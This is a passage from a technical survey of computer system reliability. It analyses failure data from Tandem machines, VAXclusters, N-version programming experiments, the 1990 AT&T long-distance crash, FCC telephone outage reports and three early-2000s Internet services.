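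The usual calculation for mirrored discs covers only that kind of coincidence. Lee and Iyer's model of an eight-processor machine shows how far software departs from it. They set the software failure rate at 0.32 a year to match the 30-year software MTBF in Gray's census, and took the other numbers from the reports.

```
software failures                                 0.32 a year
× share that halt both processors of a pair       0.165
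× share of those that bring the system down       0.57

= 0.030 a year
+ single halts that need a full restart           0.004 a year

= 0.034 a year

= one system failure in about 30 years
```

In the model, a halted processor returns to service after twenty minutes. The chance of an unrelated software failure in that time is about one in 80,000, compared with about one in six that the original fault also takes down the backup. Faster repair, which helps a great deal with discs, therefore had virtually no effect on the result in Lee and Iyer's sensitivity analysis.

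The mean time between failures (MTBF) depended on the number of software failures, the share that also stopped the backup, and the share of these double halts that spread to the rest of the machine. Reducing either share by a fifth raised the MTBF by about 20%, roughly as much as an 18% reduction in software failures. When a double halt spread, it usually did so through the discs. If both processors that controlled a set of discs halted, programs on other processors lost their files, and those processors halted too.

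Of the 18 failures that brought down a whole system, 12 began in a process pair that was unrelated to discs but ran on the same two processors as a disc's process pair. Placing the pairs on different processors could have prevented up to two thirds of the system failures without fixing any bugs.

Preventing repeat failures from bugs that Tandem already knew about would have brought an even larger gain. Of the 153 reports with a confirmed software fault, 110, or 72%, described a fault that someone had reported before. Known faults recurred because fixes took time to write and test, some did not work, and installing one could require a planned outage. Lee and Iyer thought the most important reason was probably that customers who had not encountered a bug feared that the fix would cause new problems. According to the model, eliminating the recurrences would have tripled the MTBF, to nearly 90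 years. By that estimate, the caution that Gray had endorsed gave up a large improvement in reliability, though the model does not include the outages that the extra fixes would have caused.

A third copy looks much less promising than a second. Gray had dismissed it because, with two copies, operators and other causes would already dominate. Lee and Iyer add that a fault which has stopped two processors may well stop a third. A third copy would probably have saved far fewer than 12 of the 17 cases in which the second met the same fault. That figure assumes every retry has the same 70% chance of success, but two failures in a row are evidence of a Bohrbug. A third copy would have had a better chance in the four cases where the backup hit a different bug.

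This also weakens Gray's hope that a remote replica would guard against most software faults. In a system built from process pairs, most software faults that cause an outage do so after one backup has already failed to handle them, so the remote site is in effect a third copy. Its different load and hardware should help with some of these faults, but the success rate of the spooler's first retry is not a fair guide to how often the remote site would survive them.

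### Evidence from ordinary software

Tandem tested its operating system more thoroughly than most companies test their programs. In *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, Chandra and Chen (2002) studied recovery systems that need no knowledge of the program they protect, such as those based on checkpoints. They found that these systems worked well after faults in the operating system but poorly after faults in the application. The recovery system has to save the application's state to restart it, and the saved state was often already corrupted.

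In 2000 the same two researchers tested Gray's hypothesis on three widely used open-source programs: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. They narrowed thousands of bug reports and messages down to 139 distinct bugs with serious effects, mostly crashes, then assessed whether a retry would have worked for each one.

| Program | Bugs | Recur whatever the surroundings | Need a condition likely to last | Need a passing condition |
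|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 139 | 113 | 14 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 139 bugs (9%) were Heisenbugs whose failures a retry would probably have avoided. Among the others, Apache crashed whenever someone submitted a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when asked to count the rows of an empty table. A backup would have crashed on the same request. Some of the other failures happened because a disc was full, and it is likely to be full for the backup too.

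This finding may not contradict Gray's, because Gray counted failures in operation, while this study counted distinct bugs. One Heisenbug may cause hundreds of failures, and a Bohrbug may cause few because users learn to avoid it. People are also less likely to report a crash that they cannot reproduce. The researchers acknowledged both problems. They also suggested that open-source programs were gaining features too quickly to reach the maturity that Gray's argument requires.

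They also assumed a stricter kind of recovery that restores the application's whole state and always repeats the request. Tandem's backups did not fully meet either condition, which was part of the reason they survived. The researchers interpreted Lee and Iyer's data as showing that only 29% of GUARDIAN's faults were transient. That figure is the 40 successful retries divided by all 138 single halts, including 26 with no known cause and 50 that did not test a retry. Counting only the 40 successful and 17 unsuccessful retries gives a success rate of 70%.

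The bugs in GUARDIAN and the open-source programs may not have differed much. Races and timing problems accounted for 14% of the faults in GUARDIAN, and transient conditions accounted for 9% of those in the open-source programs. Gray was right that a backup often survives a bug, at least on machines built like Tandem's, but he was probably wrong if his hypothesis means that most bugs in released software are transient. A failed request sent to a second copy of an ordinary web server is less likely to succeed.

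### Machines that share resources

Copies that are less separate can fail together, as happened in Digital Equipment's VAXcluster, a group of computers with shared resources. Tang, Iyer and Subramani (1990), in *Failure analysis and modeling of a VAXcluster system*, analysed error records from a cluster and found that about 40% of all failures came in bursts involving several machines. Errors in shared resources caused more than 46% of the failures even though the system recovered from over 99% of such errors, so these errors must have been very common.

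Redundancy still helped. Tang and colleagues calculated how long the cluster's expected level of service would take to fall by half. It would take 18 hours if the work needed all seven machines, and 80 days if three were enough.

Tang and Iyer, in *Impact of Correlated Failures on Dependability in a VAXcluster System*, directly measured the correlation between trouble on different machines. A correlation of 0 means trouble on one machine doesn't help predict trouble on the others, and 1 means they always have trouble together. The average correlation was 0.62 for errors, because the machines shared resources, but only 0.15 for failures, which Tang and Iyer describe as not high.

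Even 0.15 does a lot of harm to a backup. Suppose that each of two machines is down 1% of the time, and that the correlation applies to those periods:

```
both down, independent        = 0.01²                        = 0.01%
both down, correlation 0.15   = 0.01² + 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.99   ≈ 0.16%
```

The pair is down about 16 times as often as it would be if the two machines failed independently. It is still down far less than a single machine, but nearly all of its downtime comes from the correlation between their failures.

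*Analysis and modeling of correlated failures in multicomputer systems* (Tang and Iyer, 1992) found that most correlated failures in two VAXclusters were related to errors in shared resources and spread from one machine to another. Software errors also occurred together. *Analysis of the VAX/VMS error logs in multicomputer environments* describes two overlapping patterns, a slow one of regular errors and a fast one of bursts and simultaneous errors on several machines. It identifies the network software as a suspected weak point. Double halts on Tandem's machines spread in a similar way, through the discs.

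### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second copy of the same program does not protect against a Bohrbug, but a different program might. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. If there are only two programs and they disagree, there is no majority, but the system can still switch to a safe state. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the results differed.

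The case for extreme reliability assumes that separately written programs fail independently, just as the calculation for mirrored discs assumes that the discs do. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers who work separately still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

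Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each student's program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project, and emailed their questions. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

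The programs were good: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

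Some pairs of programs would have given no protection. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed in every one of the same cases. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, several students forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

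N-version programming improved reliability in the experiment, although the experiment is sometimes taken as proof that the method does not work. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of the cases. Knight and Leveson later reported an average of 0.004% for three programs with a vote, an improvement of between 15 and 20 times. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have given about 0.0001%, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who relied on the independence calculation would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

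Process pairs would not have helped these programs much, because most of the faults that Knight and Leveson describe are Bohrbugs, which give the same wrong answer to the same input every time. One exception was a function that, on one path, returned whatever happened to be in memory, so its result was acceptable on some calls and not on others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, first author on the taxonomy of faults and failures, had done much to develop N-version programming, and he and three former students attacked the experiment over several years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply is one side's account of a bitter argument and needs some care, but its main points are easy to check against the numbers.

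The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. The critics also objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a later experiment at UCLA. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because it let the programmers choose their methods. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

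Critics of Knight and Leveson's result cited a UCLA experiment in which six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. Only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as Knight and Leveson had often seen in their own data. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't show whether programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for that.

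*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a further experiment, led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment used a method close to UCLA's and again found that failures were not independent. The average failure rate was 0.6% for single programs and 0.02% for groups of three, a thirtyfold improvement.

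The critics may still be right that a more disciplined process would remove most shared faults, since nobody had compared two processes on the same task. All of these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications. But one good counterexample is enough to show that independence cannot be assumed, and NASA supplied a second.

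American aviation rules in effect allow a critical system one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that the arguments from judgement are too weak to take the place of an experiment.

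Outside such systems the main obstacle was cost, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Lee and Iyer considered this prohibitive for large programs and saw process pairs as a cheaper alternative. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. But models that share errors could still write programs that fail on the same inputs, as the students' programs in Virginia and California did.

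## The United States telephone network, 1990 to 1994

Telephone companies were working on fault-tolerant computers before Tandem existed. According to Toy's *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, the Bell System, the AT&T-led group that dominated American telephony until 1984, began developing computer-controlled switches in 1953. A switch connects one telephone line to another. Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, notes that even a switch with few features may run several million lines of code. AT&T expected its switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year.

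Switches have duplicated hardware, as Tandem's machines did, but they also depend heavily on recovery code. About half of a switch's software is dedicated to detecting and correcting errors. If a switch fails anyway, the others route calls around it. Rerouting requires information about which switches are working, so the switches exchange status information throughout the day. In January 1990, a bug in how AT&T's switches handled that information crashed the company's network.

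### Nine hours on 15 January 1990

AT&T's long-distance network had 114 switches, all of the 4ESS type. They set up calls by exchanging messages over a separate signalling network, and each switch had two processors for these messages. In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114, intended to let them reach a backup signalling network faster when the main one had trouble.

The new software also changed how a switch returned to service after a short absence. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, quotes an explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave to the trade magazine *Telephony*. A returning switch used to send a message that it was working again, which its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software, it just started sending calls, and the first call to each neighbour served as the signal that it was back.

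Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reposted the company's own technical report, which gives the sequence:

1. At about 2:30 p.m. a 4ESS in New York City had a minor hardware problem and began its normal recovery routine, which takes four to six seconds. It asked its neighbours to send no new calls, and they marked it as out of service.
2. The New York switch recovered and sent out calls. In each neighbour, the first call made the signalling processor start updating its record of which switches were working.
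3. The flaw left the processor vulnerable for several seconds during this update. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of its data.
4. The damaged processor went out of service to restart, and its twin took over. A second pair of closely spaced calls hit the twin, which cut the whole switch off from the signalling network.
5. When that switch recovered it sent out calls of its own, and its neighbours became vulnerable in the same way.

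This timing bug was a typical Heisenbug, but the second processor gave less protection than Tandem's backups did. Within seconds, the second processor took over the same stream of calls from the same neighbour, so the rare condition was likely to recur.

The exact mistake in the code is less certain. An email dated four days after the crash, which Leonard (1990) quotes in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*, attributes the crash to a misplaced "break" instruction. The programmer had meant it to leave an "if" clause, but in C it leaves the surrounding "switch" statement, so the processor would have skipped code it needed to run. The story is plausible, but the forwarded copy of the email is missing its headers, and AT&T reported only "a software flaw".

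The chain reaction could continue as long as each returning switch knocked out at least one other on average. AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which failed. They then suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors, and by 11:30 p.m. they had cleared the last link. *All Circuits are Busy Now* instead attributes the recovery to lower traffic late in the evening. Either would have helped, because fewer messages meant fewer closely spaced pairs. On Tuesday AT&T went back to the old software, and it later reproduced the fault in its laboratory. A caller had told reporters that he and some friends had broken into the New York switch, but the laboratory result makes a break-in an unlikely explanation of the crash.

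Contemporary reports agree on the size of the network and the length of the outage. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) also says that the network had 114 switches and that the outage lasted nine hours, from about 2:25 to 11:30 p.m. Customers dialled 148 million calls that Monday and 83 million went through, so 65 million failed.

The 65 million failed calls presumably include repeated attempts by the same callers, so fewer than 65 million conversations were lost. A hotel spokeswoman said in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) that it might take ten calls to get through. The same article gives about 80 million calls for a normal business day. AT&T can hardly have carried 83 million on a public holiday with nine hours of trouble, so the two figures probably count different things.

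### Why no switch was safe

AT&T executives said the trouble could have started at any switch. All the switches had the flaw, so none was immune to the chain reaction. If AT&T had installed the update in a dozen switches and waited a few months, the same event would probably have affected only those dozen. A few weeks might not have been long enough, since the network ran the new software for about a month before anything went wrong, and laboratory tests had also missed the bug.

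AT&T's two main rivals, MCI and US Sprint, also used the new switching technology and reported no problems. Their software was presumably different, so they in effect provided the independent backup that AT&T's own duplicated processors did not. The Pacific Stock Exchange's trading network was designed to switch to another carrier. Residential customers could also have reached a rival by dialling an access code, but few would have known it, and AT&T's operators at first refused to tell them.

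### Kuhn's two rankings

More large outages followed in 1991. One cut off most long-distance service to and from New York City and delayed or cancelled 1,174 flights. According to *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey by GAO, the audit office of Congress, nobody knew how often such outages happened, not even the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone companies. The FCC began to require outage reports in 1992.

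Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, classified the reports from April 1992 to March 1994. According to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), an industry group, companies at first had to report outages of at least 30 minutes that could affect more than 50,000 customers. They voluntarily lowered the threshold to 30,000 in June 1992, and the FCC did not revise its rules until August 1994. Kuhn gives the threshold simply as 30,000.

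Kuhn counted the outages from each cause and added up their customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. For example, a 20-minute outage affecting 10,000 customers comes to 200,000 customer-minutes.

| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Average customers | Average minutes | Customer-minutes (millions) | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
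| Mistakes by company staff | 77 | 25% | 182,060 | 149 | 2,349 | 14% |
| Mistakes by others, mostly cut cables | 73 | 24% | 83,936 | 360 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Hardware | 56 | 19% | 95,690 | 160 | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software | 44 | 14% | 118,200 | 119 | 356 | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 159,000 | 828 | 3,124 | 18% |
| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 276,760 | 1,124 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 85,930 | 456 | 111 | 1% |
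| Total | 303 | 100% | | | 17,093 | 100% |

Company staff caused the most outages, but overloads, which caused only 18, accounted for the most lost customer-minutes. An average overload lasted almost 19 hours and resulted in about 420 million lost customer-minutes, compared with 8 million for an average software outage. Counting outages gives large and small ones equal weight, whereas a very large outage can dominate the total of lost customer-minutes. Two natural disasters, for instance, accounted for more than four times as many lost customer-minutes as all 44 software outages combined.

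The first ranking is the better guide to how often each kind of defence fails. The second is closer to what customers suffer, but it depends on very few events and overstates the effect of overloads. An overloaded switch refuses new calls without cutting off those in progress, yet the reports count every customer it serves, including those who did not try to make a call. Kuhn acknowledges this. Excluding overloads raises software's share of customer-minutes only to 4%, so they do not explain why that share is so low.

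### Was software really a small cause?

Kuhn found software's small share surprising in such a complex network, and it is even more surprising given that Gray's 1990 census attributed 62% of outages to software. Gray counted outages rather than customer-minutes, so his 62% is comparable to Kuhn's 14%. Kuhn's total also includes outages from hazards that mostly don't affect a computer room, such as diggers cutting cables. Software caused about a quarter of the outages he considers to be under the companies' control, which are those from hardware, software and the companies' own staff.

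His definition of software is also narrow, covering only errors in the code itself. Staff who installed mismatched versions, botched an upgrade or entered wrong data went under human error, with 31 outages between them. In September 1997, for example, an employee loaded wrong data into a signalling processor and stopped AT&T's toll-free service for 90 minutes, as *Critical Infrastructures You Can Trust* recounts. Kuhn's scheme would probably make that a data-entry error. The effect on his figures is considerable:

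| Share of what the companies controlled | Outages | Customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the code | 25% | 9% |
| Errors in the code, plus staff mistakes in installing software and entering data | 42% | 38% |

Eight outages that followed software maintenance or upgrades accounted for 871 million lost customer-minutes, more than twice as many as all the errors in the code caused. At least in these two years, changing the software therefore disrupted service more than existing bugs did.

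Even 42% is well short of Tandem's 62%. Reporting may account for part of the gap. Telephone companies had to report large outages to a regulator whatever the cause, while Tandem's customers under-reported their own mistakes. The 30-minute minimum also lowers the telephone figure, because it excludes short software outages, such as when a switch fails on a bug and restarts in twenty minutes.

Kuhn's explanation is that manufacturers wrote good software, half of it to catch errors, and that people could step in quickly. Operators watched the switches around the clock, and manufacturers could correct a switch's code from thousands of miles away. Staff fixed many failures in under an hour. In a significant number of software outages, they only had to restart the switch, as Gray would have predicted for soft bugs.

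Software outages were the shortest of all, which supports the part of the explanation about quick repair. The larger software outages also tended to be shorter, since they totaled 356 million customer-minutes, well below the 620 million that the averages would give if size and length were unrelated. But software outages affected more customers on average than hardware outages did, which does not suggest that recovery code or rerouting kept them small.

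The case for recovery code is weaker. All the switches had it, so Kuhn couldn't compare switches with and without it, and the reports leave out the faults it masked. However, 31 of the 44 software outages happened in what Kuhn calls recovery mode, presumably while the switch was already dealing with another fault. Recovery code runs for a small fraction of the time, so it was far more dangerous per hour of use than the rest of the software. It may well have prevented many more outages than it caused, but this study can't establish that.

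Kuhn also credits loose coupling, a term he borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, for the network's reliability. A loosely coupled system has slack, and the telephone network had it because calls could take many routes. But this also required switches to exchange information, which made their interactions complex. Kuhn gives the 1990 crash as the most spectacular example of the harm this complexity could do, but thinks the network probably gained more than it lost from loose coupling.

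His table implies that the network was available at most about 99.994% of the time, which is still very good but below the "more than 99.999%" he claims. Even if each of the roughly 258 million people in the United States in 1993 had been a separate customer, 17.1 billion customer-minutes of outage over two years would come to 33 minutes each per year. Availability of 99.999% allows only about five.

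The most serious doubt about Kuhn's result concerns the years he studied. His 44 software outages affected about 5 million customers. GAO had asked the companies about outages in 1990 and 1991, using a lower threshold of 10,000 customers and 15 minutes. It found that software caused 198 of 1,006 outages (20%), but that these affected 37 million of the 69 million customers affected by all outages. One outage in 1990 accounts for 21.7 million of the 37 million. GAO does not name it, but it was almost certainly AT&T's crash. Even without it, software outages affected more customers than outages from any other cause.

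Software may have improved after 1991, when the companies were under pressure from the FCC and had begun to share the causes of their outages. Enriquez, Brown and Patterson, in *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, repeated Kuhn's analysis on the reports for 2000 and added a third measure, the number of blocked calls. Software's share was 7% or 8% on all three measures, while mistakes by company staff and contractors made up 33% to 40%. Overloads had fallen to 1% or 2%, so Kuhn's figure of 44% did not last. But Enriquez and colleagues excluded four outages whose figures were out of line with the rest. Excluding them hardly affects the count of outages, but it could greatly change total customer-minutes if the four were large.

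A rough estimate for the 1990 crash gives an idea of how much a single event can matter:

```
1990 crash: 21.7 million customers × 545 minutes
            × about half of calls failing          ≈ 5.9 billion customer-minutes
Kuhn's 44 software outages, two years              ≈ 0.36 billion customer-minutes
```

GAO counted circuits rather than people for long-distance outages, so the first figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If that figure is right, one such crash every 33 years would lose as many customer-minutes as all the ordinary software outages in between, and a two-year study would have about a 1 in 17 chance of including it. Kuhn's 2% fairly describes software in a period without a network-wide crash, but his data cannot show how often such crashes happen.

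## Three Internet services in the early 2000s

Large websites of the early 2000s relied on redundancy as heavily as Tandem's customers and the telephone companies did, but they built it from hundreds of cheap PCs and released new software every few days or weeks. Gray had advised customers to leave a working system alone, but a website that was growing and adding features could hardly do that.

Oppenheimer and colleagues obtained failure records from three Internet services on condition of anonymity. Online was a portal that offered email and newsgroups. Content stored files for its customers and delivered them around the world. ReadMostly was a busy site whose users mostly read data and rarely changed it. *Architecture and Dependability of Large-Scale Internet Services* (Oppenheimer and Patterson, 2002) describes how the three were built.

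| | Online | Content | ReadMostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a day | about 100 million | about 7 million | about 100 million |
| Machines | about 500 | about 500 | over 2,000 |
| Data centres | 2 | 4, plus machines at about a dozen customers' sites | 4 |
| Months of records | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Component failures | 296 | 205 | not available |
| Service failures | 40 | 56 | 21 |

All three services had the same basic layout. A switch passed each request to one of many front-end servers, which ran the service's programs but stored nothing permanently, so one could easily replace another. Back-end servers held the data, which each service stored differently. Online kept the data of each group of about 65,000 users on a single file server, which could survive the loss of one disc. If the whole server failed, those users lost access. Content kept a second copy at a twin site. ReadMostly kept copies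 within each site and across sites and used them all at once. This is practical only when data rarely change, because each change has to reach every copy.

### Counting the failures

Online and Content gave the researchers access to their problem-report databases, and ReadMostly supplied the post-mortems it wrote after every major failure. The researchers read the operators' notes on every problem, rather than getting their figures from a few database queries as they had expected, because the operators' entries for the cause or starting time often contradicted those notes.

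The researchers counted a service failure when a problem would have kept users from part of the service or made it much slower. None of the services had kept adequate records of what users experienced, so the researchers judged this from the notes and the design of the system. Every failure counted equally, however many users it affected.

About 14% of component failures at Online became service failures, compared with 27% at Content. Content had about 19 service failures a month and Online about six, but Content's count includes trouble with machines at its customers' sites. ReadMostly's post-mortems cover only failures that users noticed, so they can't show how many other failures redundancy masked.

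The researchers attributed each service failure to the first component that failed, counting operators as components. In one failure at Online, for example, a software upgrade changed how a program on the front-end servers asked the database for usernames and email aliases. The database could not answer the malformed requests, and the program kept repeating them until the database was overloaded and every service that used it went down. Staff restored service by going back to the old software and rebooting the machines.

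Under the researchers' rule, this was a software failure. They note that Gray blamed the last component in the chain, which here would have been an overloaded server. They found few such cascades, so the choice of rule probably has little effect on their totals. A bigger limitation is that the failure does not count as an operator error, although it began with a change that staff had made. The operators' share therefore understates how often changes to the system caused trouble, as Kuhn's narrow categories did for the telephone network.

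### Which failures redundancy masked

Oppenheimer and Patterson give a breakdown for one month at Content, in which 99 component failures led to 20 service failures. These are the four largest categories:

| What failed first | Component failures | Became service failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on a server | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| Network, cause unknown | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Operator working on a server | 18 | 9 | 50% |
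| Server hardware | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Software failures were more than twice as common as operator errors, but operator errors caused nearly twice as many service failures. If redundancy had masked operator errors as well as it masked software failures, only about two of the 18 operator errors would have affected users, and Content would have had 13 service failures that month instead of 20. The numbers are small, but a gap this large between operator errors and software failures would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

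The larger sample from 2003 led to the same conclusion. At both Online and Content, hardware and software problems caused more component failures than operator error did, but operator error was the leading cause of service failures. *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* cites the operators' share as 19% to 36% across the three services. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought their results for Online and Content were strikingly close to Gray's 42% for administration. Later studies of cloud services, however, found a lower human share.

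"Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?" explains that operator errors are hard to mask with redundancy because operators tend to work on files that affect the whole service or a large section of it. When a disc fails or a program crashes on one machine, another machine can take over its work. But a wrong line in a shared configuration file affects every machine that reads it, leaving no correct copy to switch to.

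The origins of the failures show the same effect. More than half of the service failures at Online and Content started on the front-end servers, the most interchangeable machines in the system, largely because operators had misconfigured them.

This finding may be flawed because operators' errors may be underreported. Monitoring software reports a failed server whether or not users notice, but an operator who mistypes a setting and corrects it a minute later may never file a report. If the databases left out most of the harmless errors, the true share that redundancy masked was higher than 50%. Redundancy would have masked operators' errors at Content as well as it masked software failures only if operators had made about 74 errors that month and recorded just one in seven of the harmless ones. In that case, operators would also have erred more often than software failed, and both halves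 of the finding would be wrong.

Nagaraja and colleagues provide a partial check on under-reporting, because they recorded every command their operators typed. They built an auction site with eight servers and asked 21 volunteers, from graduate students to professional administrators, to maintain or repair it. In 43 sessions the volunteers made 42 mistakes, and 19 of these (45%) reduced the amount of work the site could do. The share at Content was similar, at 50%. The auction site was much smaller than Content and had only one database server, so the close match may be luck, but it makes under-reporting an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

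### A mail server with the wrong settings

At each of the three services, configuration errors made up more than half of the operator errors that caused service failures, and at one service they made up nearly all. The rest were procedural mistakes, such as moving a user to the wrong file server. Operators made most of their recorded errors during normal maintenance, such as adding machines or upgrading software. They made only a minority while trying to fix another problem, so the pressure of an emergency explains few of the errors.

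In one case at Online, users noticed that articles they had posted to newsgroups sometimes did not appear. A posting to one of Online's own moderated newsgroups took an indirect route:

1. A program on the front-end servers converted the posting into an email and sent it to a special mail server.
2. The arrival of the email started a script that checked whether the sender was a valid Online user.
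3. The check depended on another program, which looked up usernames and aliases.
4. If the check failed for any reason, the mail server discarded the posting without telling anyone.

An operator had configured the mail server not to run the lookup program, without realising the server needed it. Every check then failed, and the server silently discarded all the postings it received by this route.

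No hardware had broken, and each program was working as written. A second mail server with the same settings would have discarded the same postings. The mail server was also not fail-fast, so a failover mechanism had nothing to detect. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest testing the service by posting an article and checking whether it appears in the newsgroup, which would have caught the mistake. They recommend running such tests after every configuration change as well as every software change.

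Another operator at Online accidentally shut down three of the six front-end servers for one group of users by giving the same command to each in turn. The servers had no remote console or remote power control, so someone had to travel to the data centre to restart them. For 37 minutes, that group's email and similar services ran at half their normal performance.

### How long repairs took

Operator errors often took much longer to repair than other failures, and according to Nagaraja and colleagues they were the largest contributor to repair time at two of the three services. Oppenheimer and colleagues measured repair from the moment staff detected a problem, so their figures exclude the time before anyone noticed that Online's mail server was discarding postings. The figures also depend on how urgent the staff thought a problem was, so a long repair may reflect low priority rather than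 a cause that was hard to find.

The auction-site experiments suggest that finding the cause is a large part of fixing an operator's mistake. People who have just made a mistake usually believe they did the job correctly. One expert forgot to give the site's programs permission to use a new database. This made the whole site unavailable, and the expert needed 45 minutes to find and correct the error. Two other volunteers, one of them an expert, left a server's name twice in a configuration file. The site lost between 50% and 90% of its capacity, and they gave up after searching for about 20 minutes.

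### ReadMostly's network failures

ReadMostly was the exception, with 16 of its 21 service failures (76%) in the network. Judging from Oppenheimer and Patterson's percentages, network software caused four of these, operators three and network hardware two. The other seven had no known cause, often because the problem was at an Internet provider whose records the researchers could not see. Some of those may also have been errors by the provider's operators.

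ReadMostly was also the only one of the three with duplicate switches inside its clusters, so its high share of network failures looks odd at first. The monthly rates explain it. ReadMostly had fewer than three network failures a month, while Content had at least four in the month for which a breakdown exists. Outside the network, ReadMostly had only five failures in six months, compared with at least 14 in a single month at Content. ReadMostly's network was therefore probably no worse than Content's, and its share was high because so little else failed. (The comparison flatters ReadMostly somewhat, since it wrote post-mortems only for major failures.)

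Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that other failures were rare because the programs were simpler and better tested, there were more redundant servers, and there were fewer day-to-day changes. Three services are too few to show how much each of these reasons mattered, but the last one is consistent with Gray's advice.

Networks were hard to protect with spares. Two supposedly independent lines out of a data centre often shared a physical link a short distance away, so a single failure could cut both. Networks also tend to fail gradually. An overloaded switch may drop some messages and delay others, so the service becomes slow and erratic but does not stop clearly enough to trigger a failover.

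### Which remedies would have helped

The researchers examined the 40 service failures at Online to see which techniques could have prevented each one or reduced its effects. Testing the running system, as in the newsgroup example, would have helped in 26 cases. Better monitoring and reporting of component failures would have sped up detection or repair in more than 10. Additional redundancy would have helped in nine, including the accidental shutdown, where Online lacked a second way to control the servers. Automatic checks of configuration files also looked useful. These counts overlap because more than one technique could have helped with the same failure.

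The researchers did not count one loss that supports the case for better monitoring, because it affected staff rather than users. One service lost its entire database of problem reports during the study. (The paper is inconsistent about which service it was, naming Online in one sentence and Content in the next.) The service copied the database to a second machine every night and was supposed to back it up to tape, but a configuration problem had stopped the tape backups a year and a half earlier. Staff gave the repair low priority because the second machine still held a copy. Then the disc with the original failed. Later that evening, before anyone had noticed the failure, an operator wiped the second machine to reinstall it, destroying the last copy.

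Once the cause of a failure is known, it is easy to think of a test that would have found it, so hindsight makes remedies look better than they are. Oppenheimer and colleagues tried to allow for this by crediting only tests that a sensible engineer might have run beforehand, such as replaying old user requests after a software change. They also acknowledge that realistic tests are hard to write and need rewriting whenever the service changes. But their count of 26 does not account for the failures that the tests themselves might cause on a live system.

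Nagaraja and colleagues built a working version of such a remedy. An operator takes a server out of service, changes it and places it in an isolated part of the cluster. The system sends it copies of real users' requests and compares its answers with those of a server that is known to work. If the answers match, the changed server returns to service without further changes to its configuration. The researchers found that this method would have caught 28 of the 42 recorded mistakes. They judged that tests on a separate copy of the site would have caught only 17, partly because operators can make new mistakes when they repeat a change on the real system.

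An automatic configuration check did less well. One version of the web server in the experiments checked its configuration file for invalid entries before starting. The check caught three mistakes but missed several entries that were valid but wrong, such as a path to the old version's files.

Comparing answers cannot fully check a change that is meant to alter what the service does, because a correctly changed server will give different answers from the unchanged servers. The system can still look for obvious faults such as missing pages, but it has no correct server to compare with the first one changed. If a mistake on that server passes the check and the server becomes the standard for the others, the comparison will not detect the same mistake on them.

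## Cloud services: public reports and the providers' own records

A cloud provider owns large data centres and rents out computers, storage or software over the Internet. Many companies now rent servers they would once have bought, so one provider's outage can stop the services of dozens of other companies. Providers know far more about these outages than outsiders do, and they choose what to publish. Some researchers have inferred the causes from public reports, while others have worked with a provider's staff and read its internal records.

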